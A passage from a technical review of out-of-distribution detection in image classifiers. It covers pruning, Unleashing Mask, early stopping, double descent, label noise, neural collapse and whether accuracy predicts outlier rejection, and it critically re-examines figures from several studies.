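4. Return the surviving weights to their saved values and train again.

Nine rounds of pruning leave about 13% of the weights. Every round includes a nearly complete training run, so the final network takes roughly ten times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. The full method, called Average of Pruning, also averages the weights during the last run.

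In tests with MSP on six outlier sets, pruning lowered the average share of outliers that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 accepted from 50.0% to 46.2%, and adding averaging lowered it to 46.0%. For a much wider network, the share fell from 46.2% to 41.6% with pruning and to 37.2% with both. The comparison doesn't include a network with averaging alone, so it doesn't show how much averaging, the less demanding step, achieves without pruning.

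The gains were larger for the nearest-neighbour score. The ResNet-18's outlier acceptance fell from 34.4% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7% to 58.0% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 94.98% to 94.89% on CIFAR-10 and rising slightly on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues removed 80% of the weights in a single step, the method improved the AUROC of MSP by less than one point on each of three outlier sets, and the largest gain for any score was 2.7 points.

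The pruning results partly support the idea that detection declines late in training because the network has spare weights for memorisation. Removing more weights weakened the late decline, until the network lost weights it needed and AUROC fell again. But removing weights at random made detection worse, so a smaller network is not automatically a better detector. Pruning also helped less when training continued without first resetting the surviving weights to their saved values.

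Cheng and colleagues also compared the features of a batch of CIFAR-10 images and a batch of LSUN images. Most features were similar across the two batches in the ordinary network but clearly different in the pruned one. This fits their account of shared features, but the comparison does not show whether those features are related to memorised images. Measuring Feldman's memorisation scores in ordinary and pruned networks would test that link.

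Pruning methods that remove weights during a single training run need less computation, but they improved detection less. Three such methods reached an AUROC of 92.1–93.1% with ResNet-18, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

### Forgetting with a loss floor

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues, called Unleashing Mask, starts from a finished network and tries to take it back to the earlier stage. They first switch off a small random share of the weights in every layer, usually between 0.5% and 3%, and measure the average loss $\hat\ell$ of the damaged network on training images. Then they restore the weights and continue training with the objective

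$$|\ell-\hat\ell|+\hat\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss.

Suppose $\hat\ell$ is 0.6, roughly the value used on ImageNet. If the current loss is 0.9, the objective is also 0.9, and training lowers the loss as usual. If the current loss is 0.1, the objective is 1.1, and training can reduce it only by raising the loss. The loss therefore settles near 0.6. A network that has memorised its training images has a loss near zero, so training with this objective makes it unlearn some of what it has learned.

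The random damage is meant to show how much. Atypical images should be more sensitive to small changes in the weights, because the network hasn't found a general pattern that covers them. The damaged network fails on these images first, and its loss roughly matches that of a network that never learned them. In Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet examples, light damage led to mistakes mainly on images with cluttered backgrounds and unclear outlines, and heavier damage also affected simple ones.

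But the objective contains only the average loss, and a network can reach a given average in different ways. An average of 0.6 could mean that the network has forgotten a minority of images, with a loss near zero on 87% of them and a probability of 1% for the true class of the other 13%. It could also mean that the network has become less confident about all the images and gives the true class of each a probability of 55%. Better detection after this treatment is therefore weak evidence that atypical images caused the decline.

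A variant called UMAP leaves the original weights unchanged. It learns which weights to switch off so that the reduced network has the desired loss. The reduced network supplies the detector's score while the original network still predicts the class, so classification accuracy stays the same. This requires a second calculation for every image.

This table shows results with the energy score, in the order ordinary network, Unleashing Mask, UMAP.

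| Network and training set | AUROC (%) | Outliers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 92.1 / 93.7 / 94.0 | 42.7 / 33.3 / 30.7 | 94.0 / 92.8 / 94.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.7 / 91.7 / 88.8 | 58.5 / 40.4 / 50.2 | 93.9 / 92.7 / 93.9 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 76.3 / 76.2 / 75.6 | 78.5 / 74.1 / 72.2 | 74.9 / 64.6 / 74.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.0 / 76.1 / 77.4 | 81.4 / 74.3 / 68.2 | 75.0 / 59.1 / 75.0 |

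Unleashing Mask lowers accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lowers accuracy by 10 points for one network and 16 for the other, which would rule it out for most uses. With only 500 training images per class, a CIFAR-100 network may depend more on its unusual examples. UMAP does not lower accuracy, but neither version raised the DenseNet's AUROC on CIFAR-100.

The averages in the table are also somewhat inflated. Zhu and colleagues say they used SVHN to tune the share of weights to switch off, yet the averages match their results for individual outlier sets only if SVHN is included. Without it, the largest gain, for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, shrinks from 18 points to about 13, which is still substantial.

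More worryingly, Unleashing Mask did not help the networks reject outliers that resemble the inliers, and sometimes made them worse at it. When the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 had to reject CIFAR-10 images, Unleashing Mask raised the share it accepted from 82% to 90%. For the Wide ResNet, the share rose from 81% to 89% with Unleashing Mask and 94% with UMAP, while AUROC fell from 77% to 64% and 61% respectively. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 accepted about 55% of CIFAR-100 images, and neither version reduced that share. The gains came from outliers such as textures, landscapes and rooms. Perhaps the details that a network learns last are those that distinguish a known animal from a similar unknown one.

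The method did better on ImageNet than pruning had. For a standard ResNet-50 with the energy score, the average share of accepted outliers fell from 57.5% to 47.3% with Unleashing Mask and to 55.0% with UMAP. The four outlier sets did not include SVHN, but they consisted of textures, scenes, and plants and animals, so the test provides little evidence about outliers chosen to resemble ImageNet classes. The comparison also omits classification accuracy.

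Either version takes much less computation than Average of Pruning. Twenty epochs of tuning reduced the share of outliers the CIFAR-10 DenseNet accepted to 33.0%, though its accuracy was 91.7%, a percentage point lower than after 100 epochs.

### Early stopping and other guards against overfitting

Early stopping, the usual protection against overfitting, keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out inliers. It is unlikely to help much here, because if accuracy keeps rising until the end of training, the most accurate checkpoint is a late one, as it was in every run of Henriksson and colleagues' two-network study.

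Zhu and colleagues tested early stopping based on accuracy with two CIFAR-10 networks. Using the energy score, the early-stopped DenseNet accepted 37.8% of outliers, compared with 38.3% at the final checkpoint. The early-stopped Wide ResNet accepted 67.6%, compared with 58.5% at the final checkpoint, even though its AUROC was slightly higher. Its accuracy differed by only 0.13 points between checkpoints, so the increase in accepted outliers looks more like the fluctuation that Cheng's group described than an effect of stopping early.

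They also tested two other standard protections. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, and dropout switches off random units at each step. Their networks already used mild weight decay, and they conclude that stronger versions of these methods bring limited benefits and often reduce accuracy. This holds for the DenseNet. Ten times the usual weight decay raised the share of outliers it accepted from 38.3% to 47.4%, and strong dropout raised that share to 68.2% and severely reduced its accuracy.

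The same changes did help the Wide ResNet, though. Stronger weight decay reduced outlier acceptance from 58.5% to 51.0%, and strong dropout reduced it to 52.8%, both without any loss of accuracy. UMAP reduced it to 50.2%, so increasing the weight decay before training gave nearly the same benefit. These are single figures without a measure of spread, and the unmodified DenseNet accepts 38.3% of outliers in this comparison but 42.7% in the main one, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

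Early stopping is also used in unsupervised outlier detection, where the aim is to stop training before the network fits outliers mixed into the unlabelled training images. That reason does not apply to a classifier trained only on inliers, because its training set contains no outliers.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the outliers it will meet

If engineers had the outliers that a classifier will meet in use, they could measure detection at each checkpoint and keep the best one. Because they don't, they have to choose a checkpoint using inliers or substitute outliers.

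Test accuracy and test loss are the obvious signals for when to stop training. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, following either one would have meant training to the end. In Henriksson and colleagues' two-network study, test loss tracked AUROC across training methods, not across moments within a run. Test loss may therefore help an engineer choose between training methods and still be useless for deciding when to stop.

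The training error is more promising. In both studies that followed networks through training, detection declined as the network fitted the last few training images. A rule could therefore stop training shortly before the training error reaches zero, without using any outliers, but it would need a specific threshold. Zhu and colleagues tried to calculate one from the network itself, in the form of a loss floor, but they still needed SVHN to decide how many weights to switch off. The exact value may not matter much, since floors lower than the calculated one also improved detection on ImageNet.

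An engineer cannot reproduce the network from epoch 60 of a 100-epoch run by planning a 60-epoch run. With a cosine schedule, the learning rate at epoch 60 of the longer run is still about a third of its starting value. The shorter run would reduce it almost to zero by epoch 60, and detection might also decline late in that run. Tajwar and colleagues compared only completed runs, in which the decline appeared after 200 epochs. The engineer has to save checkpoints during the longer run, and an early checkpoint is usually less accurate.

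The alternative is to test each checkpoint on substitute outliers, but results for ODIN show that this can be badly misleading. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned its temperature and pixel shift for a CIFAR-100 network on the same SVHN house-number images that they used for the test, AUROC rose from 81.2% with fixed settings to 96.2%. With CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as the outliers, the fixed settings, which shift no pixels, were already the best, so the pixel shift tuned on SVHN would have been the wrong choice.

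Unleashing Mask made the CIFAR-100 networks better at rejecting most outliers but worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 images. Earlier checkpoints probably have the same problem, because the method imitates an earlier stage of training. If they do, an engineer who uses images of house numbers or textures to choose a checkpoint will stop training too early for outliers that resemble the known classes.

One way to get substitutes that resemble real out-of-distribution inputs is to withhold a known class from training, as in a benchmark that Tajwar and colleagues cite. An engineer could train without one class, note the point in training at which the network best rejects it, repeat this for other classes, and then train the final network on all of them. If the best point differed greatly from class to class, no single checkpoint would be a safe choice. Since networks trained in the same way can differ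 considerably in AUROC, the engineer would need several runs for each withheld class to tell a real difference from chance.

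## Experiments that vary network size and label noise

A network needs enough weights to memorise its training images, and it must memorise some of them to fit wrong labels. Researchers can therefore change how much a network overfits by changing its size or corrupting its labels. These experiments complement those that follow a network through training, where the learning rate and accuracy change along with the degree of fit.

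### Double descent

As many models grow, their test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak occurs at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit the whole training set. The classical account includes only the first fall and the rise, which starts once the model is flexible enough to fit the noise in its training data.

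A linear model with $p$ weights and $n$ noisy training examples shows why. If $p$ is much smaller than $n$, the model can't fit every example, so much of the noise averages out. If $p$ equals $n$, usually only one set of weights fits every example, noise included, and those weights may have to be huge. If $p$ is larger, many sets of weights fit perfectly. The standard method picks the set with the smallest weights overall, which usually gives less extreme predictions.

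Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether outlier detection follows the same curve. For a classifier with two classes, let $\hat f(x)$ be the probability it gives to one of them. They compare it with an ideal function $g$, which is close to 0.5 on outliers and close to the best possible classifier on inliers. The OOD risk is the average squared difference on inliers plus the average squared difference on outliers:

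$$R_{\text{OOD}}(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(\hat f(x)-g(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[(\hat f(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

If $g$ is 0.5 on an outlier, a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.20 to the sum in the second average, and a probability of 0.55 adds only 0.0025. The risk therefore depends on the probabilities themselves, while AUROC depends only on their ranking. A classifier that gives every outlier 0.90 and every inlier 0.99 has a perfect AUROC but a high OOD risk.

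Their theorem concerns a linear model whose inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian features. A linear function of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives each training example a logit, and a function such as the sigmoid turns logits into probabilities. This function must be strictly increasing, with a positive and bounded slope. The learner sees the noisy logits and fits them by least squares using only $p$ of the features. A further technical condition excludes some special arrangements of the data. Let $A$ be the squared length of the ideal weights on the features in use and $B$ the same for the features left out. Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that the expected OOD risk lies between two fixed multiples of

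$$c(n,p)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}(B+\sigma^2)+B & \text{if } p\le n-2,\\[2mm] \infty & \text{if } n-1\le p\le n+1,\\[1mm] \left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)A+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}(B+\sigma^2)+B & \text{if } p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

Suppose there are 100 training examples, the noise variance is 0.25, and there are 1,000 features with equal weights whose squares sum to 1. Then $c$ is 1.3 when the model uses 20 of the features, 12.5 with 90, 13.6 with 110, 2.0 with 200 and 0.9 with all 1,000.

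The theorem can't be right as stated. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the OOD risk can never exceed 2, let alone become infinite. The error is in the lower bound, whose constant comes from integrating over inputs whose $p$ features in use are all exactly zero. Such inputs have probability zero, so the constant is zero. The upper bound doesn't have this problem, but an upper bound that goes to infinity doesn't prove that the risk itself rises. The proof also treats the weights behind the training labels as if they were the weights of $g$, which makes sense only if the best ordinary classifier already gives outliers a probability near 0.5.

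An experiment with a similar model gives better evidence for the peak. Ben Ammar and colleagues passed 1,000 artificial training examples, generated to resemble two CIFAR-10 classes, through a layer of random ReLU units and trained only the weights after it. They varied the number of units from 2 to 10,000 and scored each input by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. With 1,000 units, the same as the number of training examples, AUROC dropped to around 50%. The model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 to both inliers and outliers. The score separated the two better with 100 or 10,000 units, and somewhat less well with 500 or 5,000 than with either of those.

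### Wider networks trained with wrong labels

Ben Ammar and colleagues then varied the width (the number of channels or hidden units per layer) of real networks while keeping the depth constant. They used ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, a plain four-block convolutional network (CNN), and two transformers, ViT and Swin. The convolutional networks had base widths from 1 to 128, compared with 64 in an ordinary ResNet-18. The researchers trained these networks for 4,000 epochs so that every width could converge, and they repeated each experiment five times.

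Most of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomly swapped to make double descent easier to see, while the test labels were correct. The outliers came from CIFAR-100 and five other datasets of textures, scenes, plants and animals, and objects. Ten detectors, including MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, scored the inputs.

As width increased, accuracy and AUROC both rose, dipped near the interpolation threshold and then recovered to varying degrees. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was at a width of about 10 for ResNet-18 and 8 for ResNet-34, although the exact width at which detection dipped varied with the detector and outlier set. AUROC followed accuracy most closely for detectors based on logits. With the Mahalanobis distance, some networks showed no second rise in AUROC.

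The table compares the best narrow network, below the threshold, with the widest one. The last column counts all 42 combinations of seven detectors and six outlier sets in the published results.

| Architecture | Accuracy of widest relative to narrow | AUROC with MSP, CIFAR-100 outliers (%) | AUROC with energy, CIFAR-100 outliers (%) | Combinations in which the widest had the higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
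| CNN | 0.99 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 70.8 → 70.2 | 11 of 42 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 71.2 → 75.4 | 67.6 → 73.6 | 41 of 42 |
| Swin | 1.07 | 61.9 → 65.4 | 55.5 → 66.9 | 40 of 42 |
| ViT | 0.89 | 65.2 → 63.0 | 63.1 → 66.8 | 37 of 42 |

The CNN clearly does not recover. With energy, its AUROC on a set of scenes was 68.1% when narrow and 59.7% when widest, though its accuracy was nearly the same. Ben Ammar and colleagues write that the ViT does not reliably beat its narrow version either, but their figures support this only for MSP, which got worse on four of the six outlier sets. With energy, the ViT's AUROC rose on all six sets, by between 4 and 14 points, even though the widest version was about a tenth less accurate.

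When the researchers removed the label noise, accuracy and AUROC levelled off near the threshold instead of dipping, and ResNet-18's highest accuracy rose from 83.4% to 94.5%. The dip is therefore mainly a danger for systems trained on many wrong labels. An ordinary ResNet-18 is also about six times as wide as the network at the threshold, so an engineer who uses a standard design on a data set of this size is unlikely to end up at the threshold.

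Varying depth gave a similar curve, but increasing size helped less. Among ResNet-like networks with a fixed width of 10, the deepest had an AUROC of 68.8% with MSP on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.6% for the best shallow one.

### A width sweep with a different result

Cheng and colleagues also varied width, using a 28-layer Wide ResNet, but found a different pattern. As the network got wider, test accuracy rose steadily, while AUROC rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting in networks with more weights than the task requires.

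Label noise can explain the dip in Ben Ammar's experiment. Cheng's experiment had no label noise, but that difference doesn't explain why AUROC fell for its widest networks, because detection followed roughly the same curve as accuracy in Ben Ammar's runs with correct labels.

The training schedule may matter more. Cheng and colleagues normally trained for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped twice. A wider network usually fits its training images in fewer epochs, so the widest networks probably trained the longest after their training error had neared zero. Cheng and colleagues saw detection decline at this stage within a single run, so the width sweep may partly measure training time. Ben Ammar's convolutional networks trained twenty times as long, with a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate. If a late decline eventually levels off, every network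 above the threshold could have gone through it, and it would not show up as a difference between widths. Comparing networks of different widths at the same training loss would help to separate the effects of width and training time.

The choice of detector also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with a Wide ResNet ten times the standard width, both trained on CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet was more accurate (79.7% against 75.8%), but its average AUROC with the energy score was lower (78.0% against 81.4%). Its AUROC was higher (84.0% against 81.0%) with ViM, which adds to the energy score a measure of how far an image's features lie from the directions common in the training data. The two networks differ in more than size, but an engineer choosing between them by AUROC would pick a different network with each detector.

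### Neural collapse

Ben Ammar and colleagues use neural collapse to explain why only some networks benefit from extra width. Neural collapse is a pattern that can appear in the last-layer features of a large classifier when training continues after the training error has neared zero. The features of all pictures in a class gather around one point, and these class points lie at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96°. The classifier then effectively picks the class whose point is nearest.

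A standard measure of the gathering is

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left[\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\right],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division. For a single feature with two class averages at 1 and −1, the spread between classes is 1. If the variance within each class is 0.5, NC1 is 0.25. If that variance shrinks to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.05.

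Tight clusters leave most of the feature space empty, so outliers have more room to fall outside them. Ben Ammar and others also argue that the features of outliers become closer to perpendicular to those of inliers during training. NECO, a detector Ben Ammar had earlier helped design, relies on this. It measures how much of an image's feature vector lies in the directions spanned by the class points, and scales the result by the highest logit.

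But tight clusters of inliers don't guarantee that outliers stay outside them. A network that discards all differences between trucks may also discard what distinguishes a truck from an unfamiliar vehicle, and map both to the same point. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because several groups saw detection get worse as the training error approached zero, which is when collapse should begin.

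The width experiments offer some support for the theory. From the best narrow network to the widest, NC1 fell from 1.35 to 0.69 for ResNet-18, from 35.1 to 20.7 for Swin and from 29.5 to 12.7 for the ViT, and most detectors improved on all three. For the CNN, NC1 rose from 2.37 to 2.71, and most detectors got worse. NC1 hardly changed in the depth experiment (1.53 and 1.57), where the best shallow and deep networks detected outliers about equally well. Unlike the change in accuracy, the change in NC1 also predicts the ViT's improvement, and an engineer could compute it without any outliers. However, these are only five comparisons, and Ben Ammar and colleagues call for tests on more data sets.

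The results for NECO, a detector designed to exploit collapse, fit less well. In the widest ResNet-18, the most collapsed network in the table, NECO's AUROC was within half a point of MSP's on all six outlier sets. In the widest Swin and ViT, which had collapsed far less (their NC1 values were many times higher), NECO beat MSP on every set, by 2 to 11 points.

Different measures of collapse also give conflicting results. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, nearly all the variation in the features lies in about ten directions. The researchers found that variation dropped steeply after the tenth direction in ResNet-18 and Swin but declined only gradually in the CNN and the ViT. By this measure the ViT resembles the CNN, yet its detection mostly improved with width. NC1 may be useful for comparing versions of one architecture, but the evidence that collapse itself causes better detection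 is weak.

### How wrong labels affect detection

Ben Ammar's networks were all trained on data with either 20% wrong labels or none. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, varied the number and type of wrong labels and tested 20 detectors. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with either 100 fine or 20 coarse classes, and a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites. Each dataset has both correct labels and noisy ones from real sources. Three people had labelled every CIFAR-10 picture, and three ways of combining their answers gave error rates of 9%, 17% and 40%.

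For each set of real noisy labels, the researchers made two artificial sets with the same error rate. One spread the errors uniformly. The other reproduced how often people confused each pair of classes but chose the affected pictures at random. Including the correct labels, this made 22 training sets. They trained three architectures three times on each set and saved an early and a final checkpoint from each run, which gave 396 classifiers. The test labels were always correct. Most of the seven outlier sets, such as handwritten digits, satellite images and food, looked very different from the training pictures.

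Even when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 points. The table lists the AUROC of the best of the 18 classifiers for each set of CIFAR-10 labels. GRAM, the last detector, compares correlations between features at several depths of the network with those it recorded for each class.

| Detector | Correct labels (%) | 9% wrong, human (%) | 17% wrong, human (%) | 40% wrong, human (%) | 40% wrong, uniform (%) |
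|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked each classifier by its results on the test outliers. Chance in this selection may also explain why some detectors seem to do better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%. GRAM's lead depends heavily on the architecture. It did best with ResNet-18, but its AUROC was often below 50% with the other two architectures.

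Detectors that measure distances between features coped best overall, which seems to contradict Ben Ammar's results. In that study, the Mahalanobis distance usually did little better than chance, or worse, in wide convolutional networks. Ben Ammar and colleagues explain that a network which has fitted a wrong label places the picture near the wrong class, which spreads the true classes out too much for the distance to be useful. The results could conflict because the two studies tested different outliers, or because the best-case figures above can come from early checkpoints, before a network has fitted most of the wrong labels. A feature-based detector may tolerate wrong labels well until the network memorises them.

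### Outliers and misclassified inliers

Wrong training labels also make the classifier less accurate, and this alone can lower AUROC. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then for any one outlier set

$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}},$$

where the two terms compare the outliers with correctly and incorrectly classified inliers. Suppose these values are 93% and 50%. At an accuracy of 95%, the overall AUROC is 90.9%. If accuracy drops to 80%, AUROC drops to 84.4%, although the detector separates outliers from each group of inliers exactly as well as before.

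The 50% in this example is realistic. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that MSP had a median AUROC of about 50% between outliers and misclassified inliers, however accurate the classifier was. Only four of the 20 detectors reached a median of 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%.

Rejecting misclassified inliers along with unknown objects may be a fault or a benefit, depending on the detector's purpose. A car may benefit from rejecting both, because a misclassified pedestrian and an unknown object both call for caution. AUROC counts the rejection of a misclassified inlier as a mistake, so it can exaggerate the harm that wrong labels do to the system as a whole. But for a system that has to find new classes, perhaps to collect pictures of them, confusing them with its own errors is a failure.

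Lower accuracy explains only part of the harm that wrong labels do to detection. At the same error rate, the three types of label noise led to similar accuracy, but uniform errors generally harmed detection most and human errors least. The researchers suggest that people mislabel certain classes and ambiguous pictures more often, so the network can learn to be uncertain about those and remain confident elsewhere. With uniform errors, it becomes less confident about inliers in general.

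The problem also occurs in a more realistic setting. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on half the classes in a dataset of bird or aircraft images, and used the other half as outliers. Adding uniform label errors brought AUROC closer to 50%, as did choosing outliers more similar to the known classes.

### Memorising wrong labels and memorising unusual pictures

Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat is labelled "truck" in the training set. The features that the network has learned from thousands of other cats lead it to predict "cat", so it can fit the label only by relying on details peculiar to that photograph. This is memorisation in Feldman's sense, because the network would almost never predict "truck" for the photograph if it had not been trained on it. What the network learns this way does not help it classify new cats, and it may misclassify those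 that resemble the photograph.

Fitting wrong labels tends to lower both accuracy and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, so testing on correctly labelled pictures would reveal the problem. In Ben Ammar's experiment, accuracy and AUROC dipped at about the same network width. When the labels are correct, fitting the last, unusual training pictures can raise accuracy while detection gets worse.

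Early stopping improves the detection of out-of-distribution inputs more when some training labels are wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose early checkpoints by their accuracy on correctly labelled validation images, and almost every detector worked better with these than with the final checkpoints. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with correct labels, stopping early by accuracy brought little or no benefit.

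More memorisation does not always mean worse detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark which suggests that networks memorise human label errors more readily than artificial errors with the same rate and the same confusions between classes. Yet most detectors performed better with the human errors, which would be unexpected if the harm depended only on the amount of memorisation. It also seems to depend on which pictures a network memorises and how that changes its confidence in the others.

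## Comparisons of many finished networks: does accuracy predict rejection?

An engineer who downloads a finished network usually knows its test accuracy but has no record of how its outlier detection changed during training. If accuracy predicted detection, the engineer could simply choose the most accurate network. Several groups have compared the two across many finished networks, with conflicting results. One group found an almost perfect positive correlation, while another found that detection gets worse once accuracy passes a certain level.

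### A strong positive correlation

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC, though they had worried that a strong classifier might overfit its features to the known classes and so be bad at noticing new ones. They trained a small network with nine convolutional layers on some classes of an image set and used other classes as outliers. For example, the network learned six classes of CIFAR-10 and had to reject the other four, or learned 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and had to reject the other 180. They used five divisions of the classes per image set and three methods of training and scoring.

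Differences between the image sets may account for much of this figure. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to reject, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. The pooled results would therefore lie close to a line even if the more accurate networks were no better at rejection within each image set. Vaze's group also notes that the trend is less clear at very high accuracy, where AUROC is also close to its maximum.

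Their ImageNet test avoids this problem because all the networks classify the same 1,000 classes. It covers finished networks from several families, including VGG, ResNet and vision transformers. The outliers came from two sets of 1,000 other classes, one close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories and one further away. The correlation was 0.88 for the close (hard) set and 0.63 for the distant (easy) one. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively.

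The vision transformer did not fit the trend, but it had an unfair advantage because its pretraining data, a larger version of ImageNet, included classes used as outliers in the test. The near-perfect correlations within one family also need some caution, because a handful of networks can show a strong correlation by chance. In a similar test with CIFAR-100 as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 among four ResNets. With only four networks, its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.999.

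Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined several hundred ImageNet classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. According to Krumpl and colleagues, Galil et al. also found that more accurate networks detected outliers better when the detector was MSP.

### Raising accuracy on purpose

A correlation among existing networks does not show whether raising a network's accuracy will improve its detection. Vaze and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet by improving the training of their small network step by step. They scored each picture by its highest logit instead of its highest probability.

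| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, learning rate falls in steps, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, learning rate falls smoothly, random crops | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| The same with RandAugment | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs with RandAugment and two restarts of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| The same with warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| The same with label smoothing as well | 84.2 | 83.0 |
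| Five such networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

RandAugment alters the training pictures at random, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Label smoothing trains the network to give the true class a probability somewhat below 100% and share the rest among the other classes.

AUROC rose at every step in the table and accuracy at every step but one, and their correlation over all the settings tested was 0.93. But the two did not rise in proportion. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100, with the smoother schedule, added 13 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added less than 2 points of accuracy but nearly 5 points of AUROC. If higher accuracy caused the better detection, label smoothing should have raised AUROC much less. It probably changed the logits in a way that helped the detector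 directly.

Label smoothing is not a general remedy either. The researchers chose the smoothing strength that gave the highest accuracy on held-out inliers, and this was zero on every small image set except Tiny ImageNet.

Some of the improvement over older work came from training the networks for longer. The MSP result that other researchers usually quoted for Tiny ImageNet, an AUROC of 57.7%, came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Training for 100 epochs raised the AUROC to 68.9%. With the full training recipe, the highest logit performed about as well on average as a leading specialised method with the same improvements.

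### One architecture trained in 56 ways

Krumpl and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons varied the architecture and size of the networks as well as their accuracy. Their own 56 networks were all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differed only in how they were trained. One was the standard network, 15 came from adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to mislead the network, and 22 came from various kinds of augmentation. Seven had first learned features by comparing pictures with each other, ten used modern recipes that combine many techniques, and one had random filters that stayed fixed. The eight outlier sets ranged from classes similar to those of ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

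Among networks no more accurate than the standard network (76.19%), detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the values.) Among networks at least as accurate as the standard network, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). The correlation over all 56 networks was 0.04, which shows neither trend.

The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues report that the correlation within this group alone is also 0.38 and that no other group shows a significant correlation. Strong adversarial training reduced accuracy to 54.6% and mean AUROC to 70.6%, compared with 75.7% and 88.5% for a very weak version. The rise therefore reflects the harm done by adversarial training more than the effect of ordinary improvements in accuracy.

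A correlation of −0.08 is very weak. Its square is below 0.01, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. The reported p-value is tiny only because the calculation counts every combination of network, detector and type of outlier as a separate observation, which gives thousands of observations from just 27 networks.

However, this figure also understates how differently the networks behaved, because large differences between detectors and outlier sets swamp the differences between networks. The published table gives each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and outlier sets. The rank correlation of these averages with accuracy is about −0.58 for the 27 networks at or above 76.19% and 0.76 for the 30 at or below it. (The standard network belongs to both groups. Neither figure appears in the paper, but both follow from its table.)

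The averages also show that detection does not slide down steadily as accuracy rises:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.5 |
| RandAugment | 77.65 | 88.8 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.7 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.7 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.3 |

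AugMix and MixUp led to nearly the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by more than 5 points. A1 and A1h, two recipes from the timm software library, differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and 9 points in AUROC. Something other than accuracy must explain these AUROC differences. With only one network per recipe, the comparison can't show how much of a small difference is due to chance, so AugMix's lead over the standard network could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 15-point gap between the standard network and TorchVision 2.

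Outdated detector settings are an unlikely explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues used a separate validation set of inliers and outliers to retune the detectors that have adjustable settings.

### What the modern recipes do to the features

MixUp blends two training pictures and their labels. If a picture is 70% dog and 30% truck, the network has to learn to give those two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. TorchVision 2 uses both, together with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a moving average of the weights.

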